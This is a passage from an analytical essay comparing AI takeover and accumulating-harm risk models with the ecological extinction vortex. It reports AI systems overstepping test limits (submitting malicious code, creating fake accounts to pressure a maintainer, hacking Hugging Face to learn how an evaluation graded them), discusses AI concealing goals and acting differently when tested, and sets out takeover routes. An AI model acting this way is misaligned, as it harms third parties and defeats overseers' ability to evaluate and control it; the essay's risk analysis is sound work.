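In a simulation, researchers can observe the populations that survive as well as those that go extinct. In *How density dependence, genetic erosion and the extinction vortex impact evolutionary rescue* (2023), Nordstrom, Hufbauer and colleagues simulated populations after a sudden change in their environment. Right after the change, an average animal could expect about 0.65 offspring even without crowding, fewer than the one it needed to replace itself. A population could last only by evolving fast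 enough to fit the new conditions, which biologists call evolutionary rescue.

The researchers varied the starting size, the genetic diversity and whether crowding slowed growth. They ran each combination 1,000 times for up to 50 generations, and counted a population as rescued if its animals could expect more than one offspring on average for three generations in a row. These are the shares that were rescued:

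| Starting population | Without crowding | With crowding |
|---|---|---|
| 100 animals, high diversity | 92% | 71% |
| 100 animals, low diversity | 69% | 41% |
| 20 animals, high diversity | 44% | 36% |
| 20 animals, low diversity | 24% | 16% |

Some rescued populations later died out, including 39% of those that had started with 20 animals and low diversity and faced crowding.

Crowding is a balancing feedback, but here it made the declines worse. The larger populations were already crowded when the environment changed, so they fell faster and further. Crowding raised the odds of extinction fivefold for the large, diverse populations. A starting size that looks safe in a model without crowding may therefore be unsafe.

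Nordstrom and colleagues looked for the extinction vortex in a separate set of shorter runs. Populations that died out had less genetic variation for natural selection to act on than those that survived. Their decline in numbers and their loss of variation both sped up in the last three generations before extinction. In the final generation, they lost an average of 17% of their remaining variation.

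The evidence for the acceleration again comes only from populations that died out, so chance may explain part of it. The comparison of genetic variation includes the survivors, so it is stronger evidence for a loop in which small populations adapt slowly and poor adaptation keeps them small. But the researchers wrote the rules of inheritance and breeding themselves, so the simulation shows that such a loop can occur, not how often it occurs in nature. The original environmental change also persisted throughout, and without it the populations would have been in less danger.

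### What made the population small?

Caughley objected in 1994 that the theory of small populations neglects the outside pressures that cause populations to decline. He divided conservation biology into two paradigms. The small-population paradigm covers the dangers that come with small numbers, such as inbreeding and bad luck, and includes the extinction vortex. In the declining-population paradigm, researchers look for whatever is driving the numbers down and try to stop it.

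Research on small populations had plenty of elegant theory, while research on declining populations had almost none and solved practical problems case by case, often without much scientific rigour. Caughley described the vortex as "the physiology of a population's death rattle". He also pointed out that nobody had reported an extinction caused by genetic failure, whereas outside pressures had driven many species extinct.

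One of his examples is a population of eastern barred bandicoots, small Australian marsupials. A few hundred were left, and their number was falling by 25% a year. Researchers had carefully studied the animals' genetics and estimated their chances of survival, but nobody had rigorously studied whether cats, foxes, dogs, traffic or pesticides were mainly to blame.

Research on the Lord Howe woodhen, a flightless bird from a small Pacific island, shows what such a study can achieve. By 1920 people and the animals they brought with them had apparently confined it to the island's mountain tops. A researcher named Miller concluded that this was due to feral pigs, which ate nesting birds and their eggs but couldn't climb the cliffs. He ruled out black rats, which were widely suspected, because he trapped more of them on the woodhens' main summit than anywhere else he sampled.

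People shot the pigs between 1979 and 1981 and bred woodhens in captivity, starting with three pairs from the mountain. By 1987 there were about 180 birds. The captive birds showed none of the usual signs of inbreeding damage. The whole species had probably never had more than ten breeding pairs in the 60 years before the rescue, yet it didn't spiral to extinction, which suggests that small numbers aren't always fatal.

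In the main reply to Caughley, Brook and colleagues argue that chance, inbreeding and other harms can drive a population extinct even after the pressure that shrank it has gone. This suggests testing whether the decline continues once the pressure is removed. The same test would apply to AI. If people regained their influence once automation slowed, their losses would not have become a vortex, however severe they had been.

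The greater prairie chickens of Illinois, which belong to the same species as the heath hen, are a well-known case in support of the reply. Farming had taken most of their grassland, and although conservationists set aside reserves for them, a remnant population fell from about 2,000 birds in the early 1960s to about 50 in the early 1990s. The share of their eggs that hatched also fell. From 1992 conservationists brought in birds from larger populations in other states, and hatching rates recovered. Bringing in birds automatically raises the population but not the hatching rate, so the recovery in hatching suggests that inbreeding was part of the problem.

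The Florida panther is a similar case. Williams and colleagues note that its decline reversed only after people restored its genetic diversity by introducing several animals from healthy populations.

These rescues show that the harm caused by having few individuals can hold back a wild population, and that repairing it can help. The original cause of decline can still matter, though, since the prairie chickens also needed grassland. Caughley wanted researchers to combine the two approaches, and he thought the woodhen was the only convincing case in which they had. Shooting the pigs made the lowlands safe for woodhens again, and captive breeding supplied birds to repopulate them.

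## The case that catastrophe would be a single takeover

Supporters of the takeover model think a sufficiently capable AI would understand the people trying to control it, hide its intentions from them and act openly only once it was likely to win. The pigs that killed woodhens on Lord Howe Island, by contrast, did nothing to stop Miller from discovering the threat they posed.

In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Ord uses "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events", and calls a true existential catastrophe "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh takes this to mean that the event would be sudden, but a slow decline can also include a decisive moment. A population that dwindles for 30 years has one when it falls below its Allee threshold, though nobody may notice at the time. Ord's wording therefore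 doesn't exclude the compounding model, and the case for a sudden takeover has to rest on how AI systems would behave.

### From a goal to a takeover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its classic form. He starts from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an AI of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. In his best-known thought experiment, someone tells a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to make as many paperclips as possible. It might well understand that people want other things too, but that wouldn't change its goal.

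Bostrom's second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that very different goals often call for the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. The paperclip maker might kill people without malice, either to stop them from switching it off or to make paperclips from their bodies.

A takeover would require AI systems that pursue goals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that they will, because solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the case for a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They stress that developers train a modern AI system until it behaves as they want, rather than writing goals into it. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training.

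The next step is a lead in capability large enough to defeat resistance. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement of MIRI's position, argues that AI progress won't stop at the human level. It gives the example of the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. AI that helps build better AI could speed up such progress, although Bales notes that diminishing returns could weaken this feedback loop.

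But a board game is a poor test of whether an AI could overpower a society. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) lists ways an AI system might gain power, including hacking, stealing or earning money, renting computers, and paying or blackmailing people, and notes that each has limits. A system that outperforms the best individual may still lose to a large organisation with good technology and its own AI. A factory that makes advanced computer chips costs billions of dollars and is hard to hide.

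The last step in the argument is that a system may conceal its goals. If developers penalise a model each time they catch it lying, it may learn to be honest or to tell only the lies they can't detect, and their tests might not show which. A system that aims to be deployed has a reason to behave well until it is. Carlsmith therefore expects weaker systems to misbehave clumsily and get caught, and more capable ones to get caught less often, whether or not their goals have improved.

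AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, shows how these steps might fit together. Researchers at a fictional American company find evidence that their best model has been deceiving them. In one ending, the company slows down and people remain in control. In the other, it carries on for fear of losing a race with China. Later models win the government's trust and come to run a fast-growing robot economy, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The killing is abrupt, but people gradually hand over much of the power themselves in the years before it.

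Carlsmith breaks his version of the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. People will be able to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would do so but still look attractive to use.
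4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Their power-seeking will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe.

In 2021 he put the chance that all six premises were true at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. Such estimates are sensitive to small changes in the probability of each premise. If every premise had a 61% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all six would be about 5%, and raising each to 68% would bring it to about 10%.

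Other supporters give much higher figures. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments don't act aggressively and soon. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes extinction within a decade at more than 10%. These figures are personal judgements, and the gap between them shows how little the evidence constrains such estimates.

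### What a compounding model might miss

Under this argument, slow social decline matters mainly because a weakened society would be easier to take over. One reason it matters less in itself is that it usually takes decades, as the loss of Finland's pastures did, whereas AI can change a great deal within months.

In June 2026 METR (2026), a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that had defeated every public model METR had previously evaluated, and the tasks were too few and too easy to show the upper limit of its abilities. METR still thought it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. By November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that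 the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

If AI could seize control within a few years, a decline that takes decades wouldn't finish first. But this assumes that social losses would continue at their old pace. The same progress might let employers replace workers faster than they could with any earlier technology, so both dangers would arrive sooner.

A power-seeking AI would also differ from an extinction vortex in having a goal. Carlsmith contrasts such an AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but "isn't *trying* to not get cleaned up". Inbreeding, likewise, doesn't get worse in response to conservationists bringing in new animals. A power-seeking AI could study the balancing feedback that protects people, such as monitoring, competition or the ability to switch machines off, and try to disable it.

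An adversary could also prevent recovery. The southern white rhinoceros recovered because people protected it and nothing worked to undo their protection. People who had lost control to an AI would remain a threat to it, so it would have a reason to keep them from regaining power. In a slow decline without such an adversary, people could still change course.

This last argument is weaker than it looks. A strong Allee effect can prevent a population from recovering once it falls below a threshold, even if no adversary is working against it, as happened to the 80 animals in the earlier example. Supporters of the takeover model would have to show that human societies lack such thresholds, and none of the arguments above addresses this.

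### Whether powerful AI would leave people powerless

Most of the debate is about whether AI systems could gain great power. Bales asks the separate question of whether people would lose theirs as a result.

Whether people lose power when AI gains it depends on the kind of power. Power-to is the capacity to do things, and one party can gain it without taking it from another. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich while patients become healthier. Power-over is the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't, and if it is illegitimate, holding it necessarily disempowers someone else. The instrumental convergence thesis is about power-to, so inferring directly from "AI will gain power" that "people will lose power" confuses the two meanings.

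Bales then looks for better arguments for the same conclusion, and distinguishes three kinds of loss people might suffer. Domination means AI systems exercise illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for example because they can't get food or shelter. Disenfranchisement means humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation.

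An AI system might want to dominate people in order to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales points out that this requires abilities within a range he calls the Goldilocks zone. A system below that range couldn't control people, and one far above it would gain little from their work and have little reason to fear their anger. Even within the range, force might not be the best method. Countries often do better by trading for what they want than by fighting for it. People under attack would also retaliate with whatever AI systems they still controlled.

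An AI whose goal was to acquire as many resources as possible could take the land, energy and materials that people live on, even if people were of no use to it and posed no threat to it. Yudkowsky made this point in 2008, writing that people are made of atoms that an AI can use for something else.

This route requires an extremely ambitious system. A stock-trading program that tries to make as much money as possible, forever and by any means, might have a use for the world's resources, but a program has no use for them if its goal is to advise on one trade within the next minute.

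People could also lose influence without suffering. In one of Bales's examples, humanity keeps most of the Earth and flourishes, while AI systems use the rest of the galaxy to build a civilisation in which people have no say. Even a takeover that spared people would remove a safeguard against extinction, since people who want humanity to survive now make many important decisions.

Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems are vastly more capable than people and have unbounded goals, but he considers the arguments for those assumptions speculative.

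### What tests in 2026 found

Events in 2026 made parts of the argument less speculative. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

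In a larger incident, hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*).

Both cases fit the claim that a system will seek access and influence when they help with a task. Neither shows a long-term plan to take control, because the tasks came from people and lasted only as long as the tests.

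Newer Claude models attacked less often when the UK institute replayed its scenario with them, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Their behaviour may have improved, or they may have become better at recognising tests. Carlsmith's argument predicts this kind of ambiguity, which also makes the argument hard to refute, because good behaviour is only weak evidence against it.

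Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the danger from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The company argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it had missed. But it raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

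METR reviewed this assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

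In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more internal data and again found that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for the automation of AI research.

Low risk in 2026 is only weak evidence against the takeover model, because its supporters expect little danger from systems too weak to take over. If weakness is the main protection, that protection will shrink as models improve. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even for the coming months.

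### Ambition, rivals and warnings

Critics doubt that AI systems would have the unlimited ambition the argument depends on. MIRI replies in *The Problem* that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people. But developers train models to be useful to people rather than picking their goals at random from all possible ones, and Bales suggests that even imperfect control might give AI systems at least minimal respect for human life.

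Some people think the danger would remain even then. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) puts the existential risk above 10% even if AI systems do roughly what developers and users intend in the vast majority of situations, because of what they might do in the rest. Owen Cotton-Barratt disagrees in the same exchange, placing most of the risk in systems that consistently have large unintended goals. If he is right, the case for a single takeover still depends on AI systems being ambitious.

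Another objection to the takeover model is that several rival AI systems might have similar abilities. Each would then have to contend with the others, and people could ally with some of them. Carlsmith replies that chimpanzees are powerless compared with humans even though no single person or government rules the world. People could likewise lose power while AI systems competed among themselves, especially if the same flaw in training affected most of them.

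The comparison isn't exact, since chimpanzees didn't design humans and can't recruit any to their side. The reply also weakens the case for a single takeover, because disempowerment might not require a decisive event if many uncoordinated systems could push people aside. Carlsmith himself assumes neither a sudden jump in ability nor a single dominant AI, and his argument supports the fear of losing control to AI better than it supports the fear of a coup.

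Kapoor and Narayanan think society will get useful warnings. The agents in the 2026 incidents were bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm, and the public reaction was fierce. Carlsmith had already argued that seeing a problem is different from solving it. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and emissions are still a problem. Companies that know their systems are unsafe might use them anyway, for profit or to keep up with a competitor. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking.

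Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, sees some protection in the unreliability of today's AI agents, which can do impressive things but not dependably. He doesn't expect this to last, and worries more about how people will reorganise their work around AI to make it reliable.

### Acting before the decisive moment

If a single failure could be final, people can't count on learning from it. MIRI therefore wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. A less drastic response is to slow it down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for companies and countries to coordinate the pace of the most advanced work. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

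Kapoor and Narayanan reject the idea that rogue AI is inherently catastrophic, but they too want urgent action. They would put more money into control, which means limiting what AI agents can do even if their goals are bad, and into defences against specific dangers such as cyberattacks. Much of this spending would also be worthwhile under the compounding model. Unemployment support or stronger local institutions could do a lot to stop losses from compounding but would do little to restrain a superintelligence.

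A rule that let development continue only after a system passed a safety test would need a test that works. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that models may simply have learned to do well on the existing benchmarks. Slowing down would give researchers time to develop better tests, but Carlsmith expects more groups to become able to build such systems, so a longer slowdown would need more of them to take part.

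## The case that many harms would compound until society cannot respond

In the compounding model, criminals, employers, governments and armies use AI for their own purposes, the harms pile up, and society gradually loses the ability to deal with them. Apart from Lo and Zhao's simulated populations, three accounts of this process come closest to describing an extinction vortex.

### Small disruptions and a final trigger

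Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence abruptly wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions weakens society's resilience until an event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. Researchers usually class disruptions such as disinformation, surveillance and job losses as social or ethical risks, separate from existential ones, which Kasirzadeh thinks is a mistake.

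She describes four stages drawn from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. The process starts with a perturbation, such as a bug in one AI model. Its effects then spread through a network, as the failure of one power station can spread through a grid. Next they compound, because other systems build on the faulty output or because the effects circle back and magnify the original disturbance. Finally the system reaches a critical threshold, where a small push causes an abrupt change.

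Both hypotheses describe these stages. In the decisive version, a single superintelligence affects every part of society and nothing counteracts it. In the accumulative version, many AI systems each disrupt some part of society, and the disruptions amplify one another where they interact. As they accumulate, society becomes less able to correct itself, so the next disruption is more likely to add to the instability. This last step most resembles an extinction vortex.

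An accumulative catastrophe also ends abruptly, so the two hypotheses differ less in speed than their names suggest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which uses the same distinction, describes sudden failures that no single AI system causes. Its example is the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another in a spiral that erased about a trillion dollars of market value within minutes. People then intervened and the market stabilised.

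### A scenario for 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, when AI assistants and connected household devices are everywhere. She calls it "the perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of its harms: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

Propagandists use AI to make fake videos and messages tailored to each person, until rational public debate is nearly impossible. People who fall for them become easier to manipulate afterwards. Criminals hijack smart fridges and mirrors and link them into networks that can attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. People can no longer tell whether a document, or even a message from a friend, is genuine.

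Democracies as well as dictatorships adopt mass surveillance, so people censor themselves and trust their governments less. Automated profiling treats some groups unfairly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them. Companies resist the taxes that would pay for an adequate basic income. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-led blocs.

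The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets that AI had already made unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order, and failing AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

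Insecure devices make the attack possible, economic damage makes the markets fragile, and distrust hinders the recovery, but the rights violations have no clear part in the ending. Before the attack, the harms grow mostly because people keep deploying AI, rather than because they feed one another. Surveillance is one exception, since Kasirzadeh suggests that citizens' resistance to it may lead governments to watch them more closely. In Caughley's terms, most of the scenario describes persistent outside pressure, and something like a vortex begins only with the blackouts.

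The trigger also makes it hard to tell how much the earlier harms contributed. Kasirzadeh writes that a modest shock could bring down a sufficiently fragile society. However, losing electricity on three continents at once would be a disaster for a healthy society too. A better illustration would show a resilient society surviving the same shock that destroys a weakened one.

### Harms that weaken the response

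*A polycrisis threat model for AI*, by Bales, describes a polycrisis, meaning several crises that interact. The model consists of three claims: that AI will cause harm in several distinct ways (HARMS), that these harms will do much more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone (INTERACTION), and that the total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe (CATASTROPHE).

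Bales's assumptions rule out the main premises of the takeover model, such as the existence of AI agents with unbounded goals. But the assumptions apply only to the starting point, and later events may make them false.

HARMS is the easiest claim to accept. People might misuse AI for cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation or biological weapons. AI systems might fail in hospitals or power grids. Automation might lower wages and concentrate wealth without anyone intending it. But most of these harms are far from catastrophic by themselves. Bales illustrates their scale with the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Much of the argument therefore depends on INTERACTION.

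INTERACTION uses the additive baseline, so it is a claim of synergy but not necessarily of feedback. Suppose a cyberattack alone would cost a country £100 million and a disinformation campaign alone would cost £50 million. If the disinformation delayed repairs and so doubled the cost of the attack, the total would be £250 million instead of £150 million. INTERACTION would hold for this pair, but there would be no feedback loop unless the attack also made the disinformation worse.

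Bales says harms could also form feedback loops. In his example, disinformation disrupts society and raises unemployment, unemployment leaves people alienated, and alienated people are more susceptible to disinformation. He worries most about loops that weaken slowly or not at all with each round.

He looks for a general way one harm could worsen many others, rather than tracing every pair. His answer is that a harm could reduce society's response capacity, its ability to notice threats and act on them together. He suggests four ways AI could reduce this capacity.

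Unemployment and inequality could break the social contract. Bales draws on work by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson on inequality and political instability. As inequality rises, more people compete to join the elite. Those who fail have a reason to overthrow it and can win support from the alienated poor, and the resulting conflict weakens the state.

AI harms could also exhaust society's capacity to respond, because the people and money that deal with one harm aren't available for the next. A series of disasters may leave people too worn out or defeatist to respond well. Elites can pay for private hospitals and live in gated communities, so they might do little because they suffer less, may be less aware of the damage, and have less reason to stop it. Disinformation could also lead people to distrust reliable sources and disagree about basic facts, which would make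 it hard for them to agree on what the problems are.

Some of these losses would last longer than others. Covid left Britain's health service with little spare capacity at its peaks, but a hospital bed is free again once the patient leaves. A shortage of capacity therefore makes simultaneous harms worse without necessarily leaving society weaker afterwards. Lost trust or a broken social contract could outlast its cause, as inbreeding can in an animal population, and so fits the extinction vortex model better.

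In *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, a specialist in food and water security said that relying too much on any one technology reduces resilience, which comes from a variety of crops, techniques and tools. People who depend on AI may also lose local knowledge. This loss resembles the loss of genetic variety, which may do little visible harm until conditions change. The study's evidence for it is expert opinion rather than measurement.

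Harms can also coincide without worsening one another, for instance if banks, hospitals and power companies all use the same faulty model. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the average total loss is still the sum of the separate averages. But the worst outcomes become more likely. Suppose two failures each happen in one year out of ten. Both happen in one year out of 100 if they are independent, but in one year out of ten if they always share a cause. A society that could survive either failure but not both would then be in danger ten times as often, even without synergy or feedback.

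### Takeover in the middle of a crisis

Bales describes three routes from a polycrisis to an existential catastrophe. In one, AI concentrates power in a few people, companies or countries, and weakened institutions can't stop them. Surveillance and autonomous armies could then help those few keep their power. In another, competition leads people to hand more and more decisions to AI until they lose control of society. Bales notes that this could happen without a polycrisis.

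The third route, a takeover by AI systems, combines the compounding and takeover models. Bales lists reasons for doubting that AI systems would be capable and power-seeking enough to overthrow society as it now stands. A society in a polycrisis would be easier to overthrow. AI systems might already hold much of its power on behalf of others, so they would need less capability to seize the rest. An attempt would also be less risky, so it might be worthwhile even for a system that sought power only moderately. People would be slower to recognise the danger, agree on a response and carry it out.

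Concentrated power is also easier to capture, since a single strike can win much of it. Bales mentions this as a possible reason the Spanish conquered large parts of South America more easily than North America, where power was more dispersed.

The Allee equation illustrates how earlier losses could make a later disaster more dangerous. If the threshold is 100 animals, a disaster would have to kill more than 90% of a population of 1,000 to push it below the threshold, but only a little over a third of a population of 150. An AI system may likewise need less capability to take over a society that is already weakened. METR attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models in 2026 mostly to their limited capabilities. If Bales is right, that protection could shrink even if the models stopped improving.

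Bales doesn't present this as an independent argument that AI systems would attempt a takeover. He considers whether a polycrisis might make people warier of AI, but doubts they would be safer overall, because they would be less able to act on their concerns.

### Why the point of no return might come early

*Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (Douglas and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) tries to explain why people might not stop a danger once it became bad enough. It defines a disempowerment spiral as a feedback loop in which an ongoing threat reduces an actor's capacity to respond to that threat. For example, a criminal organisation may intimidate witnesses and corrupt the police, which makes it harder to stop and lets it corrupt more of the city.

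The paper divides response capacity into three parts. Reasoning capacity is the ability to notice a problem and work out what to do. Infiltrators in an intelligence service could damage it by tampering with information. Implementation capacity is the ability to act, which an enemy could damage by bombing factories. Coordination capacity is the ability of a group to work together, which political polarisation can erode.

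In most of their examples, the damage extends beyond the original threat. HIV destroys the immune system, and patients then die of infections that would otherwise be minor. Someone who studied only the final infection would miss why it was fatal. An AI catastrophe might similarly end in a war or a pandemic that a healthier society would have survived.

Douglas and Cotton-Barratt argue that the point of no return usually comes well before the actor is powerless. Suppose, for example, that a gang recruits one new member a year for every five it has. The police could arrest 30 members a year, but every ten members intimidate enough witnesses to prevent one of those arrests. A gang of 100 therefore gains 20 members a year and loses 20. If it starts with 90 members, it disappears within nine years. If it starts with 110, it keeps growing, and within 12 years the police can't arrest anyone.

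At the threshold of 100 members, the police can still make two-thirds of their original number of arrests. They lose control because their capacity, in Douglas and Cotton-Barratt's words, "falls behind the growing amount necessary to contain the problem".

For the gang, 100 members is an Allee threshold. Smaller gangs die out, much like the small colonies of spongy moths ahead of the main invasion. A disempowerment spiral can therefore resemble a biological invasion as much as an extinction and, like an invasion, is far easier to stop while the invader is scarce.

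Douglas and Cotton-Barratt admit they lack "a tight argument" that most existential risk takes this form. They reason that dangers from outside, such as asteroids, are much less likely over the next century than dangers people create. Humanity currently has considerable power over its surroundings, so a catastrophe that people didn't want would probably involve losing some of it. They also find it easier to imagine this loss happening almost continuously than all at once.

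That last point is weak evidence, because the ease of imagining a story is a poor guide to how likely it is. The examples also have the selection problem that affects studies of extinct populations. Many people recover from depression, and many companies survive the loss of good employees, but a list of spirals leaves them out. The concept also doesn't favour the compounding model over the takeover model, because Douglas and Cotton-Barratt expect most takeovers by AI to be disempowerment spirals too, except perhaps when an AI improves itself extremely fast.

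The three accounts aren't independent of one another. Bales says his work complements Kasirzadeh's, and he, Douglas and Cotton-Barratt thank one another for comments.

### Matching the parts to the vortex

None of these accounts mentions the extinction vortex, but its parts have rough counterparts in each of them:

| Part of the vortex | Kasirzadeh | Bales | Douglas and Cotton-Barratt |
|---|---|---|---|
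| Population size | Resilience of economic, political and military systems | Society's capacity to respond | Capacity to reason, act and coordinate |
| Allee effect | Society corrects itself less well as disruptions accumulate | Harms do more damage as capacity falls | The threat becomes harder to contain as capacity falls |
| Outside shock | A triggering event, such as a cyberattack | Another AI harm or a takeover attempt | The original threat, then others that exploit the weakness |
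| Extinction | Irreversible collapse | Entrenched power, loss of control or takeover | Permanent loss of capacity, or death |

The biggest difficulty is finding a counterpart to population size. Ecologists detect a demographic Allee effect by counting animals and plotting population growth against population size. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators of how resilient a society is to advanced AI, but notes that resilience is hard to measure because so many variables might affect it. Without an agreed measure, nobody can draw the curve that would show whether society has a threshold.

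The distinction between component and demographic Allee effects also applies to societies. Polarisation might reduce a society's ability to coordinate while better technology improved its ability to act. A loss in one component would therefore not necessarily reduce the society's overall ability to respond, just as extra food can offset the disadvantages of sparsity for the young of the sea-floor animals. A vortex would require the overall response to get worse as the society's capacity fell.

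The shock is less independent of the earlier decline in these accounts than in ecology. A hard winter arrives whether a population is large or small, but Kasirzadeh's cyberattack comes from the same spread of insecure AI that had already weakened society. A disempowerment spiral also requires the threat to continue, whereas an extinction vortex can continue after the original pressure has gone. The closest match to a vortex is the broad, lasting damage Douglas and Cotton-Barratt describe, which the victim can't undo alone even if the threat disappears.

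One of Bales's routes to disempowerment, the extreme concentration of power, hardly resembles a vortex. He expects AI to increase the capacity of some states in this case, perhaps after an earlier period of weakness has allowed a coup. Most people would lose influence, but the institutions ruling them might be very effective.

### From severe harm to permanent harm

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an account of how harm could reach civilisational scale needs a further causal argument to show that the harm would be permanent. Kasirzadeh's scenario lacks this argument. It ends in wars and global dysfunction, with irreversible collapse as a possibility.

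Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity survived and recovered when past civilisations collapsed. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Her reply explains why a collapse might be global but not why it would be permanent, since economies recovered from Covid even though it reached almost every country.

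A stronger reply, drawn from ecology, is that a collapse that struck everywhere at once would leave no neighbours to help. The prairie chickens of Illinois recovered after conservationists brought in birds from other states, and in Levins's model settlers from occupied patches refill empty ones. The neighbours of a fallen civilisation could likewise trade with the survivors or resettle its land. Douglas and Cotton-Barratt say that an actor past the threshold may still recover with outside help, but humanity as a whole has nobody outside it. But this reply works only if nearly every region fails, and regions differ greatly in how much they depend on modern infrastructure.

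However, evidence from prehistory suggests that repeated shocks can strengthen a society as well as wear it down. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, found that populations with more frequent downturns tended to recover faster. The finding is less reassuring for a global industrial civilisation, which has never had to recover from its own collapse.

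Of the three accounts, Bales's gives the clearest reason why harm might last: people who gain extreme power can use surveillance and autonomous weapons to keep it. But this resembles the takeover model more than an extinction vortex, because an adversary is actively preventing recovery. Bales also writes that such a concentration of power might destroy humanity's potential if it persisted, but he doesn't show that it would persist.

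### The responses left out

Bales acknowledges that some interactions could reduce harm. A dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, and AI might make governments more capable. He sets these possibilities aside, as he does other benefits of AI, because he expects the harmful interactions to dominate in a future that goes badly wrong.

The choice can decide whether there is a point of no return. In the gang example, the city never responds to the gang's growth. If it instead funded three extra arrests a year for every ten gang members, the gang would shrink whatever its size, so there would be no point of no return. If the city funded half as many, there would still be a point of no return, but it would double to 200 members.

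Jedlička counts Kasirzadeh's scenario among the gradual ones he finds unlikely. Her diagram of accumulative risk does show local recoveries along an upward trend in fragility, and she asks how to identify the point beyond which balancing feedback can no longer contain the damage. But her scenario gives no example of such feedback succeeding.

In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh builds on Kasirzadeh's work to suggest one reason society might not respond in time. Banks held less and less cash in the decades before the 2008 financial crisis. As long as a bank that ran short could borrow from others, the system absorbed shocks. This hid its growing weakness, so individual shortages didn't lead to stricter rules. Society could similarly absorb each AI harm until it suddenly couldn't.

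This is a better argument for a late response than leaving responses out. But the financial crisis did not become permanent, and regulators afterwards made much more use of stress tests, which estimate whether banks could survive a sudden shock.

### Governing risks that accumulate

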